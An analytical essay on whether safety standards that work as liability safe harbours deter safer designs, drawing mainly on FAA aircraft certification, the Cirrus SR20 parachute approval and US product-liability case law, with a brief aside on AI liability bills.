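# Safety standards as liability safe harbours: whether they discourage better designs, in aviation and in AI

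## The claim and the terms it rests on

Safety standards are rules and technical specifications that limit the danger a product may pose. Some describe a particular design, and sometimes a manufacturer has a different design that it believes is safer. The manufacturer can still build the standard design, which the regulator already knows how to check, and its lawyers can point to the rule after an accident. If it builds its own design instead, it has to pay for tests that might persuade the regulator, and an injured person's lawyer may ask why it departed from accepted practice.

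Critics of such standards argue that this choice is lopsided because the standard works as a safe harbour, a rule that wholly or partly protects a firm from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. They say firms keep protected designs that they could improve, and safer designs go unbuilt. But nearly every engineer with a new design believes it is safer, and some of them are wrong, so a standard that requires them to prove it may prevent more deaths than it causes.

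### Approval before sale and lawsuits after harm

An American aircraft manufacturer needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, to sell its aircraft. The FAA grants this permission in stages, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described in an opinion. A type certificate confirms that a new design performs properly and meets the safety standards in the regulations. A production certificate confirms that the copies will match that design. Each new aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate to fly legally.

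*Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (Cosgrove 1994) describes how a new technology gets onto an airliner. Design teams check it against FAA rules before they commit to it. If it is a new material, they test samples from many batches for strength, fatigue, corrosion and cracking. Failure analyses must show that the chance of losing the aircraft to a failure or combination of failures is one in a billion or less. Component, ground and flight tests follow. In the early 1990s the whole programme took four to five years, about a year longer than two decades before. Throughout, the manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA, which can withhold the certificate if it has doubts.

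A lawsuit begins after an injury or death, when the victim or the family sues the manufacturer, usually under state law. A judge or jury decides whether the manufacturer must pay, and the plaintiff (the person suing) normally has to prove the case. The trial may come decades after the approval. Cosgrove complained that a design can meet the rules of its day and still draw criticism 20 years later for falling short of newer ones.

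### Prescriptive, performance-based and consensus standards

A prescriptive standard fixes the design, feature or method that a firm must use. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, gives the example of a rule requiring a hazard warning sign with a certain colour scheme. A firm with evidence that workers notice a different colour scheme sooner must still use the required one.

A performance-based standard sets the required result and leaves the method open. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR 1700.15* (2015), at least 85% of children in a test must fail to open child-resistant packaging, such as a medicine bottle with a safety cap, and at least 80% must fail after a demonstration of how to open it. *16 CFR Part 1700* (2015) bars the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from prescribing specific packaging designs. However, according to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA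 FAQs*, the commission accepts no alternative test methods, so a firm that designs its own cap must still use the prescribed test to show that it works.

A consensus standard is a technical specification that an industry body has agreed on. ASTM International, one of the largest such bodies, publishes a specification for toys that covers hazards such as small parts a child could choke on. Under federal policy, as ASTM summarised it, agencies should check whether the process for writing such a standard was open and balanced, sought consensus and gave participants due process. The term describes who wrote the standard and how, so the content may be prescriptive or performance-based. The standard is voluntary until a regulator or legislature adopts it, as Congress did with the toy specification in 2008.

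These categories are hard to separate in practice. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research institute, a court observed that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that cars must have lights. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* cites the White House budget office's view that it is misleading to call a standard performance-based if there is only one feasible way to meet it. People also apply the label to rules that require a firm to run a management system, with internal plans for finding and reducing risks. Coglianese and Menzies object to that usage in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), because such rules prescribe a process without requiring any demonstrated reduction in accidents.

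Coglianese's classification also includes liability law, at the opposite corner from the warning sign. Liability attaches to the harm itself, and the firm must work out how to avoid it. A safe harbour therefore lets a firm meet the broadest requirement in the system, not to hurt people, by meeting a much narrower one.

### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

A manufacturer is liable for negligence if the plaintiff shows that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability applies even when the defendant took reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable if the animal hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took.

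Strict liability is somewhat easier on product makers than on tiger owners, because the plaintiff must usually prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it, and plaintiffs often prove one by comparing the design with an alternative. *Aviation Products Law in Manufacturing and Design Defects* describes the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks at reasonable cost and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Not every state uses this test, and some ask instead what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product.

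This comparison can expose a firm with a new idea to liability whether or not it uses the idea. If the firm departs from the standard, the plaintiff can point to the standard design as the alternative. If it keeps the standard design while a safer one sits in its files, its own drawings may show that something better was feasible. Peterman (1994), in *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, reported that some aircraft companies had begun destroying records they were not legally required to keep, because plaintiffs' lawyers searched through old engineering notes. When a discarded idea deserved a second look, engineers had to regenerate the data, and Peterman thought the extra cost might leave the improvement undeveloped.

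A firm that departs from a safety standard loses a piece of evidence in court, but the burden of proof normally stays with the plaintiff. The usual accounts of the critics' claim are therefore a little loose in saying that the innovator must prove its case to the regulator and then again in court.

### Permission, evidence and protection

How much that evidence is worth depends on whether compliance can bring a firm permission to sell, evidence of care, or protection from liability. A firm may have one without the others, a distinction that both manufacturers and their critics tend to overlook.

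A type certificate is permission. It makes the sale lawful and leaves open who pays if the aircraft crashes.

A manufacturer can use its compliance with safety rules as evidence at trial. In *Flip the 'Compliance Equals Safety' Defense* (Trial Magazine, 2025), the plaintiffs' lawyer Andrew Robb quotes the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, as saying that meeting a statutory standard is evidence of due care but does not settle the matter. Robb describes a trial over a tour helicopter that came down in New York's East River, where a passenger drowned in a harness that, the plaintiffs argued, had prevented his escape. The defence argued that the harness complied with all FAA regulations. An expert for the plaintiffs answered that certification does not make an aircraft safe, citing the Boeing 737 MAX. Robb writes from the plaintiffs' side, but Advocate, another magazine for trial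 lawyers, similarly explains that courts do not automatically dismiss claims against a manufacturer that met every federal rule, because Congress meant those rules as minimum standards. In some states compliance carries more weight and creates a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the court accepts unless the other side proves otherwise. A plaintiff who offers no evidence against the presumption may lose on that ground alone.

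A standard is a safe harbour only if it gives protection, meaning that compliance itself defeats or limits the claim, even where the plaintiff has good evidence of a safer design. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Protecting the Rights of Victims of Defective Aircraft* applied the term to aircraft makers in discussing preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The center argued that manufacturers would escape accountability for defective products if FAA approval automatically displaced injury claims. Legal protection comes in degrees, and people have long disputed how much of it American aircraft makers have.

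### The claim in four premises

With these terms in place, the critics' claim breaks into four premises.

1. Protection: a firm that complies with the standard faces less expected liability than one that departs from it.
2. Burden: a firm that departs from the standard must bear the cost of proving its alternative safe.
3. Deterrence: protection and burden lead firms to keep standard designs they would otherwise replace.
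4. Loss: the safer designs deterred are worth more than the unsafe designs screened out.

Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks, because a safer design reduces the number of accidents. A firm's expected liability is roughly the number of accidents it can expect, multiplied by the damages and legal fees from each. If a safer design halves the number of accidents, departing from the standard leaves the firm worse off only if each remaining accident costs it more than twice as much as one would under the standard. Evidence that courts impose little or no such penalty for departing from the standard would refute the premise.

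Premise 1 is comparative, so it would not be enough to show that compliant firms get sued. Peterman describes a manufacturer that moved its landing gear and flap controls to match an FAA recommendation and then faced a claim that the new location "confused the pilot". The firm might have faced worse claims if it had left the controls where they were.

Premise 2 is about the extra burden of departing from a standard, since compliant designs need testing too. It would be false if the regulator approved alternatives on the same evidence, and in the same time, as standard designs. Tolusic, a venture capital investor, argued in the magazine *Aerospace America* that regulatory cost leads Boeing to keep improving its tube-and-wing aircraft instead of shifting to a blended wing body. Tolusic says the FAA takes three to five years to certify changes to an existing aircraft and five to nine to certify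 a new one. These figures are some evidence of a burden, but they don't measure the extra burden of departing from a standard, because a wholly new aircraft takes longer to check even if it follows every existing rule.

Premise 3 would be weaker if firms often departed from standards, or if they kept standard designs for reasons unrelated to law. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, suggests one such reason. Cosgrove recounts that it was five years ahead of its competitors, suffered several catastrophic accidents, and lost most of its market to the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, whose makers had learned from its failures. That history could make a manufacturer cautious even without any fear of liability. Cosgrove also held that reputation and public trust drive improvements in airliners more than fear of lawsuits does. However, deterrence depends on what firms believe about the law.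 Flying's *FAA's Role in Product Liability Could Be in Jeopardy* describes a long-held understanding in the industry that federal rules displaced state injury claims, and that belief could shape designs even if courts later rejected it.

Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because an unbuilt aircraft has no accident record. It would fail if most of the designs that standards discouraged, but someone built anyway, turned out to be worse. Tolusic concedes that the loss from innovations never made is hard to calculate. He also proposes relaxing aviation's risk standards towards those of car travel, so the unbuilt aircraft he has in mind might be faster or cheaper, but he does not show that they would be safer.

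The critics need all four premises for the full claim, but premise 2 can hold where premise 1 fails. Even if courts gave compliance no weight, a firm with a new design would still have to pay for the tests and wait for the certificate, and that alone might stop it. The complaint would then be about the approval process, which changing liability law would do little to fix. Tolusic's argument is of this kind and doesn't involve lawsuits. The two premises can also reinforce each other. Peterman said that FAA engineers who had been drawn into lawsuits over earlier approvals became harder to satisfy, though he admitted that he was speaking from experience, not documented fact.

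### Why aviation is the main case

Aviation is an unusually demanding test of these premises because its design rules are detailed and its accident record is good. Peterman wrote that the rules fill "a series of books". Cosgrove put deaths in American commercial aviation at about 130 a year, compared with some 40,000 on the roads, though he credited better weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training as well as better machines.

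Litigation has still been heavy, especially over small private aircraft. For one company's line of engines, Peterman compared the cost of outside litigation and losses with spending on engineering. From 1982 to 1992 the legal costs averaged 51% of the engineering budget, ranging from 23% to 116% in single years. The FAA also has documented ways to depart from a rule. One is the equivalent level of safety finding, in which the FAA decides that a design that does not literally comply with a rule is as safe because of other features. Because these decisions are recorded, researchers can study departures that happened as well as complaints about those that did not.

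Legislators are now deciding how much legal protection AI developers should get for complying with safety requirements. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that an Illinois bill backed by OpenAI would have shielded developers with a public safety plan from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), a draft in Congress would instead make developers easier to sue. If the four premises hold for AI, a badly drafted liability shield could keep developers using today's safety methods instead of better ones.

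## How the FAA approves designs that depart from its rules

Premise 2, that a firm departing from a standard bears an extra burden of proof, depends on how much more the FAA requires of a company with an unusual design than of one with a conventional design.

### From application to certificate

An application needs little more than a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever preliminary data the company has. According to the eCFR, the official online edition of the federal regulations, a design generally has to meet the airworthiness rules in force on the day the company applies. An application lasts three years for small aircraft (Part 23 of the regulations) and five years for airliners and other large aircraft (Part 25), unless the FAA agrees at the start that the product needs longer. If approval takes longer than the time allowed, the company can extend its application,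 but the design may then have to meet newer rules, which can add requirements.

The FAA and the company next settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. Both sides want to do this early because the list determines how much testing and analysis the company has to do, and because once the list is final the FAA will add to it only to correct an unsafe condition. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, gave these reasons in its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006).

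For each rule on the list, the company proposes a means of compliance, the method by which it will show that the design meets the rule. Some rules leave the company little choice. Part 25, for example, sets minimum standards for the space around the crew, the view through the windows and the shape of cockpit control knobs. Where a rule allows more choice, the FAA publishes circulars describing methods it will accept. In one circular, *Issue Paper Process* (2014), the FAA notes that the means of compliance it describes is not the only acceptable one.

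A company that departs from the FAA's written guidance gets more scrutiny. Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an internal order, staff record a method in the project's checklist if it follows that guidance. An unusual method can require an issue paper, a formal document that sets out the problem, the FAA's position, the company's position and the conclusion. The local certification office has to consult the FAA's policy staff before closing the paper. The NTSB adds that the FAA can open an issue paper at any time until it grants the certificate, so a company with a new idea may not know until late in the project how much work it faces.

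This shows that the FAA does not treat standard and alternative methods equally, but not how large the difference is. The difference is probably larger for newcomers. The FAA recognises in its order that staff may treat a matter as routine for an experienced applicant and as significant for one with little recent experience of certification.

Testing and analysis take up most of the time and money, and a company must do this work even if it uses a well-known method. The NTSB explains that the FAA approves an applicant's data, not the technique used to produce them. The FAA therefore keeps no list of approved computer codes or standard formulas, and the applicant must show that its data are valid. The Boeing 777 took about five years to go from concept to certificate and involved more than 6,500 Boeing employees, nine aircraft and 4,900 test flights. Like Tolusic's certification times, these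 figures do not show how much of the time and work came from departing from a standard.

Finally, the company submits its design, test reports and calculations. Under 14 CFR 21.21, the company is entitled to a certificate if the FAA finds that the design meets the applicable rules and has no feature that makes it unsafe.

### Routes for a design that does not fit

The smallest departure is an unusual means of compliance. The design still meets the rule, and the company only has to persuade the FAA that it has a sound way of proving this. The public has no part in the decision, because the FAA treats issue papers as drafts and does not have to disclose them.

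If the design does not comply literally with a rule, the company can ask for an equivalent level of safety finding. It has to prove the equivalence and, under the U.S. Code, certify it to the FAA when it submits its data. The company and the agency negotiate the finding through an issue paper. When the FAA reaches its conclusion, it writes a memorandum that gives the public the technical reasons.

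When the FAA's existing rules do not adequately cover a feature because nobody anticipated it, the agency writes a special condition under 14 CFR 21.16, which is in effect a new rule for that one design. The FAA must explain why the existing standards fall short, and it may demand only what is necessary to reach the level of safety they were meant to provide. The company must then meet the new rule along with the old ones. For example, Embraer wants to automate takeoff on a passenger jet, and the FAA's proposed conditions address how much runway the aircraft needs if the speed at which it lifts its nose varies (Daleo 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

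The FAA publishes special conditions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments, but the conditions sometimes take effect before the comment period ends. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2016) for the Gulfstream G500, which protect the jet's electrical systems from unauthorised access, took effect on 15 July 2016, while the comment period ran until 29 August.

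Special conditions can also hold novel designs to a stricter standard than conventional ones. The FAA's order bars staff from using them to raise the standard for a design that has no novel features. If the agency comes to think one of its rules is too weak, it can immediately write a stricter one for a novel design, but a conventional design can usually keep meeting the old rule until the FAA amends it for everyone.

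An exemption excuses the applicant from a rule altogether. Part 11 of the regulations requires the applicant to explain why this would serve the public interest and would not reduce safety, and the FAA usually asks for public comment. One example involves an operating rule rather than a design rule. Some versions of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, have Part 25 certificates that require two pilots, while similar versions with Part 23 certificates can fly with one if they carry certain extra equipment. In 1984 Cessna obtained an exemption that let a single pilot fly the Part 25 versions. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), when commenters raised safety concerns, the agency answered that no data specifically showed that single-pilot flying was less safe, and that an exemption would reduce costs and produce data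 for future rules.

In that case the FAA decided in the petitioner's favour despite a lack of evidence, the opposite of what premise 2 would suggest. But in September 2026 the FAA announced that it would rescind the exemptions descended from Cessna's, because of safety concerns and because it had found that many users were not following the conditions. A month later, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the agency was considering whether owners could regain the permission through a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design. Owners would then have to prove to the FAA that the changed aircraft is safe with one pilot, even though pilots have flown Citations alone under the exemptions for some forty years.

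It is hard to tell how often companies use each route. In 2006 the NTSB wrote that the FAA used issue papers most often to support special conditions, but in 2014 the FAA wrote that the most common type of issue paper concerned a means of compliance. Neither agency gave numbers.

There is better evidence that departures are common overall. The FAA's *Certification of Part 23 Turbofan- and Turbojet-Powered Airplanes and Miscellaneous Amendments* (2011) rewrote the rules for small jets, and the agency cited the workload of processing exemptions, special conditions and equivalence findings for them as a reason. In its *Q4 2025 Small Airplane Issues List* (2025), the FAA warns applicants about features that need special handling. At least ten entries describe cases where a design under the older Part 23 rules may need an equivalence finding. Some of these cover ordinary features, such as the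 airspeed display in a digital cockpit, or engine gauges that show only digits, where the old rule calls for arcs and lines that make sense on a dial with a needle.

The FAA approves many departures from its rules, and some approvals are close to routine paperwork. For cockpit displays in certain small aircraft, the agency has written a policy so that it and applicants don't have to process the same finding repeatedly. It has also prepared templates for systems that land the aircraft automatically if the pilot cannot. But at the end of 2025 it was still drafting its policy for adaptive autopilots, whose behaviour is not fully predictable, and a company that wanted to install one had to work out with the agency what it would need to show. Premise 2 is therefore weak for a digital fuel gauge and much stronger for a device that the FAA has never assessed.

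### The Cirrus SR20

The best-documented case of a large departure is the SR20, a four-seat, single-engine aircraft that Cirrus Design developed in the 1990s. Cirrus wanted to omit a test that the FAA had long required of such aircraft and offer a parachute and a different wing instead.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. If one side stalls more deeply than the other, the aircraft can enter a spin, rotating as it drops in a tight corkscrew. Section 23.221 of the FAA's regulations required a test pilot to put the aircraft into a spin for one turn or three seconds, whichever took longer, and then recover within one more turn. The rule set no limit on altitude loss. Alternatively, a manufacturer could show that the aircraft resisted entering a spin even when the pilot badly misused the controls, but the FAA regarded that test as very conservative.

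EASA's *Equivalent of safety for Spin requirement* (2004), a working paper of the European Union's aviation regulator, reproduces the FAA's finding and the arguments on each side. The copy available online is on a private website, but documents in the Federal Register confirm that the FAA accepted the parachute as part of a substitute for the spin test.

Cirrus had a good reason to avoid that test. It had set the outer part of each wing at a shallower angle than the inner part, so that the outer part would keep producing lift after the inner part stalled and the pilot could still control the roll. NASA research suggested that such a wing made spins less likely but could make them harder to recover from. Because the rule tested recovery, a feature that might prevent accidents could also make the aircraft fail the test. Critics of prescriptive standards have this kind of conflict in mind.

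#### The accident review

Cirrus first proposed that the SR20's parachute, which would lower the whole aircraft to the ground, should alone count as equivalent to spin recovery. It suggested comparing the height similar aircraft typically lost in a two-turn spin with the height the SR20 lost between the start of a spin and full inflation of the parachute, allowing three seconds for the pilot to react. By this test, the SR20 would be at least as safe if it lost no more height than the others.

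The FAA concluded that the spin rule was meant to give pilots a chance to recover after accidentally losing control. Recovery requires the pilot to make the right movements and have enough height. The staff then reviewed 1,771 stall and spin accidents in records going back to 1972, using the remarks in each report to judge whether the aircraft had been above or below pattern altitude, the height at which aircraft circle an airport before landing. They assumed that a pilot could recover from above that height but not from below it.

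Only 130 of the accidents, about 7%, began above pattern altitude. Almost half of these involved aircraft that had passed much more extensive spin tests and were approved for deliberate spins. Of the rest, 87% involved weather. That left about nine accidents, roughly 0.5% of the total, in which the one-turn test might have mattered. The FAA also pointed out that student pilots had not had to demonstrate spin recovery for a private licence since 1949, and that the rate of stall and spin accidents had only fallen since then.

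These figures count only accidents, so they leave out any pilot who entered a spin at a safe height, recovered and flew home. Every single-engine aircraft in the review had passed at least the one-turn test, and the FAA acknowledged that this might be one reason it heard of so few spins at altitude. The review therefore supports the claim that being able to recover from a spin does not help most of the people who die in these accidents, but it is weaker evidence that dropping the test would be harmless.

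The agency also compared the two approaches across eleven situations, such as a botched turn towards the runway, relying on engineers' judgement rather than test results. It expected the parachute to do better than the spin requirement in six and no worse in the other five. In three of those five (a gust on takeoff, a gust on landing and a takeoff with the nose trimmed too high), it expected neither approach to save the aircraft.

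#### What the FAA asked for in return

The FAA agreed to grant relief, but it did not accept the parachute alone. Its staff unanimously saw the parachute as a last resort. They worried that a company relying on it might stop investigating how its aircraft behaved near a spin, and so might sell one that lost control easily and left the pilot no option but to deploy it.

The parachute had to recover the aircraft with no more height loss than was typical for similar aircraft recovering from the one-turn spin. In the test, Cirrus had to wait one turn or three seconds, whichever was longer, before deploying it. Cirrus also had to instruct pilots in the flight manual to deploy the parachute whenever they lost control. Cirrus's manual later listed a height loss of 920 feet for a deployment from a one-turn spin.

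The aircraft also had to pass tougher stall tests than the ordinary ones, which assumed that the pilot was coordinating the controls correctly. Pilots in accidents often are not. In the tougher tests, the pilot had to hold the stick fully back through the stall and keep the wings within 15 degrees of level without exceptional skill. The pilot also had to be able to roll the aircraft from 15 degrees of bank on one side to 15 degrees on the other with the stick still back. If the nose dropped uncontrollably, the pilot had to keep the stick back for two more seconds, and the usual recovery movements then had to work immediately. The aircraft also had to be designed so that small errors in coordinating the controls would not cause a spin.

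The parachute needed special conditions. The FAA's *Special Conditions; Ballistic Recovery Systems Cirrus SR-20 Installation* (1997) required, among other things, that serious injury on landing be improbable, that the aircraft be able to land under the parachute in winds of up to 15 knots without endangering anyone, and that both small and large adults be able to operate the handle. Because the parachute replaced something the rules required, it had to be in working order on every flight.

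The FAA asked for public comments and heard only from Cirrus, which objected to two of the draft requirements in particular. The first was that the parachute work at the highest speed the aircraft could legally fly. Cirrus argued that the structural loads would be severe, that spins begin at low speed, and that a parachute that worked only up to a slightly lower speed would still save lives. The FAA lowered the required speed to one it considered ample for spins. The second requirement was that failure be "extremely improbable", which Cirrus said nobody could demonstrate numerically for such a system. The FAA instead required a high probability that the system would work as designed.

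This exchange is some evidence that the FAA is willing to adapt its requirements. Cirrus made a technical case, and the FAA changed its mind within months. The exchange also shows that a novel design may get little outside scrutiny. Only Cirrus commented on the proposed safety requirements for its own device, and both changes made approval easier.

#### The European demand for more evidence

European regulators were harder to satisfy. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which coordinated certification in Europe before EASA took over, had a spin rule that did not accept spin resistance as an alternative. They asked Cirrus for more evidence of how the aircraft stalled and spun. After a JAA study group issued a direction in April 2000, Cirrus flew more than 60 spin entries.

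The SR20 recovered within one turn every time, losing between 1,200 and 1,800 feet. The programme covered fewer configurations than the FAA's guidance calls for, so it did not show that the aircraft could have passed the original test, and Cirrus conceded that one had to assume it could get into some spins it would not recover from. Recovery also required the pilot to push the control fully forward while the nose already appeared to point steeply down, and Cirrus thought few ordinary pilots would do this in a surprise spin. It decided to remove the recovery instructions from the manual and tell pilots to use the parachute immediately, accepting that some would destroy an aircraft they could have saved.

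The JAA accepted the new emergency procedure but drafted a special condition requiring a further stall test, flown in a steady sideslip. Cirrus and the FAA objected strongly. The question was still open when EASA issued its paper in March 2004, almost four years after the study group had asked for the flights.

In the same paper, the FAA commended Cirrus for "additional research, development, flight test, and certification work" compared with a traditional spin programme. This is the most direct evidence for premise 2 in the case, because the regulator itself said the alternative took more work. But the FAA was defending its own decision, and it gave no figure for the extra time or money. Cirrus made the spin flights to meet the European demand, not the FAA's. Cirrus may also have preferred the extra work to a full set of spin tests that its wing might have failed.

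Still, Cirrus had to bear some costs that the ordinary rule doesn't impose. According to the FAA, each SR20 that left the factory underwent a flight test to check that it met the special stall requirements, which Cirrus had to meet in place of the spin test. A competitor with a conventional design had to pass the spin test only once for the type.

### A parachute that earned no credit

Cirrus later put a parachute on the SF50, a small single-engine jet, and the FAA treated it very differently from the SR20's. The SF50 was heavier and flew higher and faster than the SR20, and its parachute was more complicated. When the pilot pulled the handle, the autopilot would try to bring the aircraft's speed to between 67 and 160 knots before the parachute opened. Given these differences, one might expect the FAA to ask for more evidence than it had for the SR20.

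The FAA did not require Cirrus to deploy the parachute in flight. It allowed the company to test the stages of deployment separately and support the results with analysis. Eleven commenters said the agency should require a full test in the air. The FAA replied that such a test would expose the crew to a controlled crash, and that other aircraft systems were normally certified from their parts. Its main reason was that Cirrus was not using the parachute to meet any Part 23 requirement, so the company chiefly had to show that the parachute was suitable for its purpose and added no unacceptable hazard. In an article on its website, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a pilots' group, noted the FAA's explanation that the applicant did not have to prove that the system worked in flight.

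The FAA demanded strong proof when Cirrus wanted to remove an old feature, but did not penalise it for adding a new one. That seems reasonable, because occupants are about as safe with a failed extra as they would have been without it, whereas a failed substitute leaves them with less protection than the rule provides. But it also steers companies towards adding devices to standard designs, which then carry the weight and expense of both the new device and the old feature. A design whose advantage comes from replacing the old feature is harder to get approved.

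The jet's approval also took a long time. Cirrus applied in September 2008, and by July 2016 the FAA was about to grant the certificate but had not yet done so. The certification basis included an amendment from December 2011, more than three years after the application. The time limit on applications may explain this, or Cirrus may have chosen the newer rules because the amendment was meant to reduce special paperwork for small jets. The parachute was only one part of a new aircraft, so there is no way to tell how much of the eight years was due to it.

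### The safety record since approval

The parachute's first serious problem appeared within a few years, when its supplier, Ballistic Recovery Systems, was testing the same unit for another aircraft and found that the SR20's parachute might not fire. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Cirrus Design Corporation Models SR20 and SR22 Airplanes* (2002) explained that the internal diameter of a part on the rocket could vary and that a nut inside might not be fully secure. If the nut was loose, pulling the handle would not release the pin that ignited the rocket.

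In March 2002 the FAA ordered owners to fit a clamp and, on some aircraft, to observe temporary operating limits. In December it ordered them to replace the activation cable and the handle's cover and bracket with redesigned parts. The directive covered 391 aircraft registered in the United States, including the related SR22s, at a cost of about $706 each. The defect was in the device that had allowed Cirrus to leave out the spin test, so until the fix, some owners were flying aircraft with no approved way out of a spin if the rocket failed.

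The defect came from variation between manufactured parts, so it might have gone undetected even if the FAA had not relaxed its reliability requirement in 1997. A certification test on another manufacturer's aircraft revealed it.

Cirrus credited its parachutes with saving about 100 lives by early 2016, AOPA reported. Even if some of those people would have survived a forced landing, that is a large number for a device the FAA once considered only a supplement to safety. But this total, which is the manufacturer's own, does not show whether the FAA was right to call the design equivalent, because the parachute also helps after a collision, an engine failure or a pilot's collapse, which are unrelated to the spin rule. Testing the equivalence finding would require comparing fatal loss-of-control accidents per hour flown in Cirrus aircraft with those in similar aircraft that passed the spin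 test, while allowing for differences in who flies them and how.

### Whether the burden is worth bearing

Defenders of the system can accept premise 2 and say that the system is meant to impose this burden. The company knows most about its design and stands to profit from it, so it should pay to find out whether it works. The FAA did approve the SR20, and its demands probably made the plane safer than Cirrus's first proposal would have guaranteed, because that proposal relied on the parachute and left the stall requirements unchanged. Cirrus may well have intended the better wing anyway, but the next company to install a parachute might not have.

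I think this reply is largely right about the SR20, but it relies on a design that succeeded. A company that considered the likely work and kept a conventional wing would have left no issue paper, so we cannot count such companies from the FAA's files.

The scrutiny also depends on someone noticing that a feature is new and might be dangerous. In November 2001 the tail fin of American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, broke off shortly after the aircraft left New York. The NTSB found that no certification standard covered how sensitive the rudder pedals could be, and that nothing in the regulations would have required the FAA to examine that part of the design more closely. The FAA can write special conditions to fill such gaps, but only if it notices them. It may give years of attention to an obvious novelty, such as a rocket-propelled parachute, and very little to a subtle change in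 a familiar control.

A separate problem is that a company's competitors can also benefit from the proof it gives the FAA. When the FAA granted Cirrus its relief, it noted that it had to make the same policy available to all manufacturers, and it later said it hoped others would follow the company's lead. Under the FAA's order on issue papers, if staff use the same paper on many projects, the policy is mature enough for published guidance, which later applicants can follow without negotiating it again. Sometimes the FAA goes further and changes the rules. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), which rewrote Part 23, added standards for better stall behaviour, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, reported a plan to add frequently used approvals to the rules for large aircraft.

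This is good for safety and for the second company to try an idea. A later applicant still has to test its own aircraft, but it does not have to persuade the FAA that the idea is acceptable in principle. The first company pays to make that case and cannot charge its competitors when they benefit from it. Even a manufacturer confident in its design might therefore do better to wait for another company to go first.

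## Whether compliance protects a firm in court

A manufacturer may still have to defend a certified design in court after an accident. According to Premise 1, a firm that followed the standard faces less legal risk there than one that departed from it. How much compliance helps depends on the state, the product and the kind of claim, and in some courts it does not help at all.

### How much compliance can count for

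*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) collects court decisions that vary in how much weight they give compliance. Pennsylvania gives it the least. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), a case about a scaffold, the state's supreme court reaffirmed that a manufacturer may not use compliance with government regulations or industry standards to show that a design's risks were acceptable. The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the product itself, and that evidence of compliance draws the jury's attention to how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards body thought.

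Other courts admit evidence of compliance and let the jury weigh it. In *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed evidence that a bicycle helmet met the CPSC's minimum performance criteria. California's supreme court took a narrower view in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), holding that a manufacturer could use evidence of industry custom to help show whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would cost, but not to prove that the company had taken care.

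Some legislatures have made compliance grounds for a rebuttable presumption that a firm is not liable. Texas presumes that a car maker is not liable if the car met the relevant federal safety standards. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), a Texas court let the plaintiffs overcome this presumption with evidence that at least one of those standards was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan has a similar statute, and a private standard can qualify under it. A federal court applying that statute in 2004 gave weight to the fact that the federal workplace safety agency had adopted standards written by Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company.

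A complete defence is rarer, but Michigan once had one for prescription drugs. Under the statute its supreme court applied in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), the maker of a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not liable, with a few exceptions. A plaintiff could not win by showing that the FDA's requirements were too weak.

Preemption has the same effect on the plaintiff but is harder to undo, because a state cannot restore a claim that federal law has preempted. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred state claims that would have required extra safety measures.

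### Why breaking a rule counts for more than following it

The usual starting point for how much weight industry practice carries is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats sailed into a storm because they had no radio receivers to pick up the forecast. Some crews carried radios, but this was not the industry's custom. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, writing that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

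This rule counts against the critics' claim, because it exposes a firm to liability for sticking to an outdated practice. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar pressure on surgeons. Doctors first used X-rays for diagnosis in 1895, and American courts were admitting them as evidence by 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to order X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. But radios and X-rays already existed, and a plaintiff can much more easily prove that a firm ignored a device it could have bought than that it failed to invent one.

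The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the summary of American injury law, applies the same idea to legal rules. Under section 288C, someone who complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume on products liability, a product that violates an applicable safety rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. A court may take compliance into account, but a product that complies may still be defective.

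The difference makes sense if safety rules are minimums. New York's highest court held in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) that a driver without headlights at night has fallen below the minimum. Someone who meets that minimum by using headlights may still be driving carelessly.

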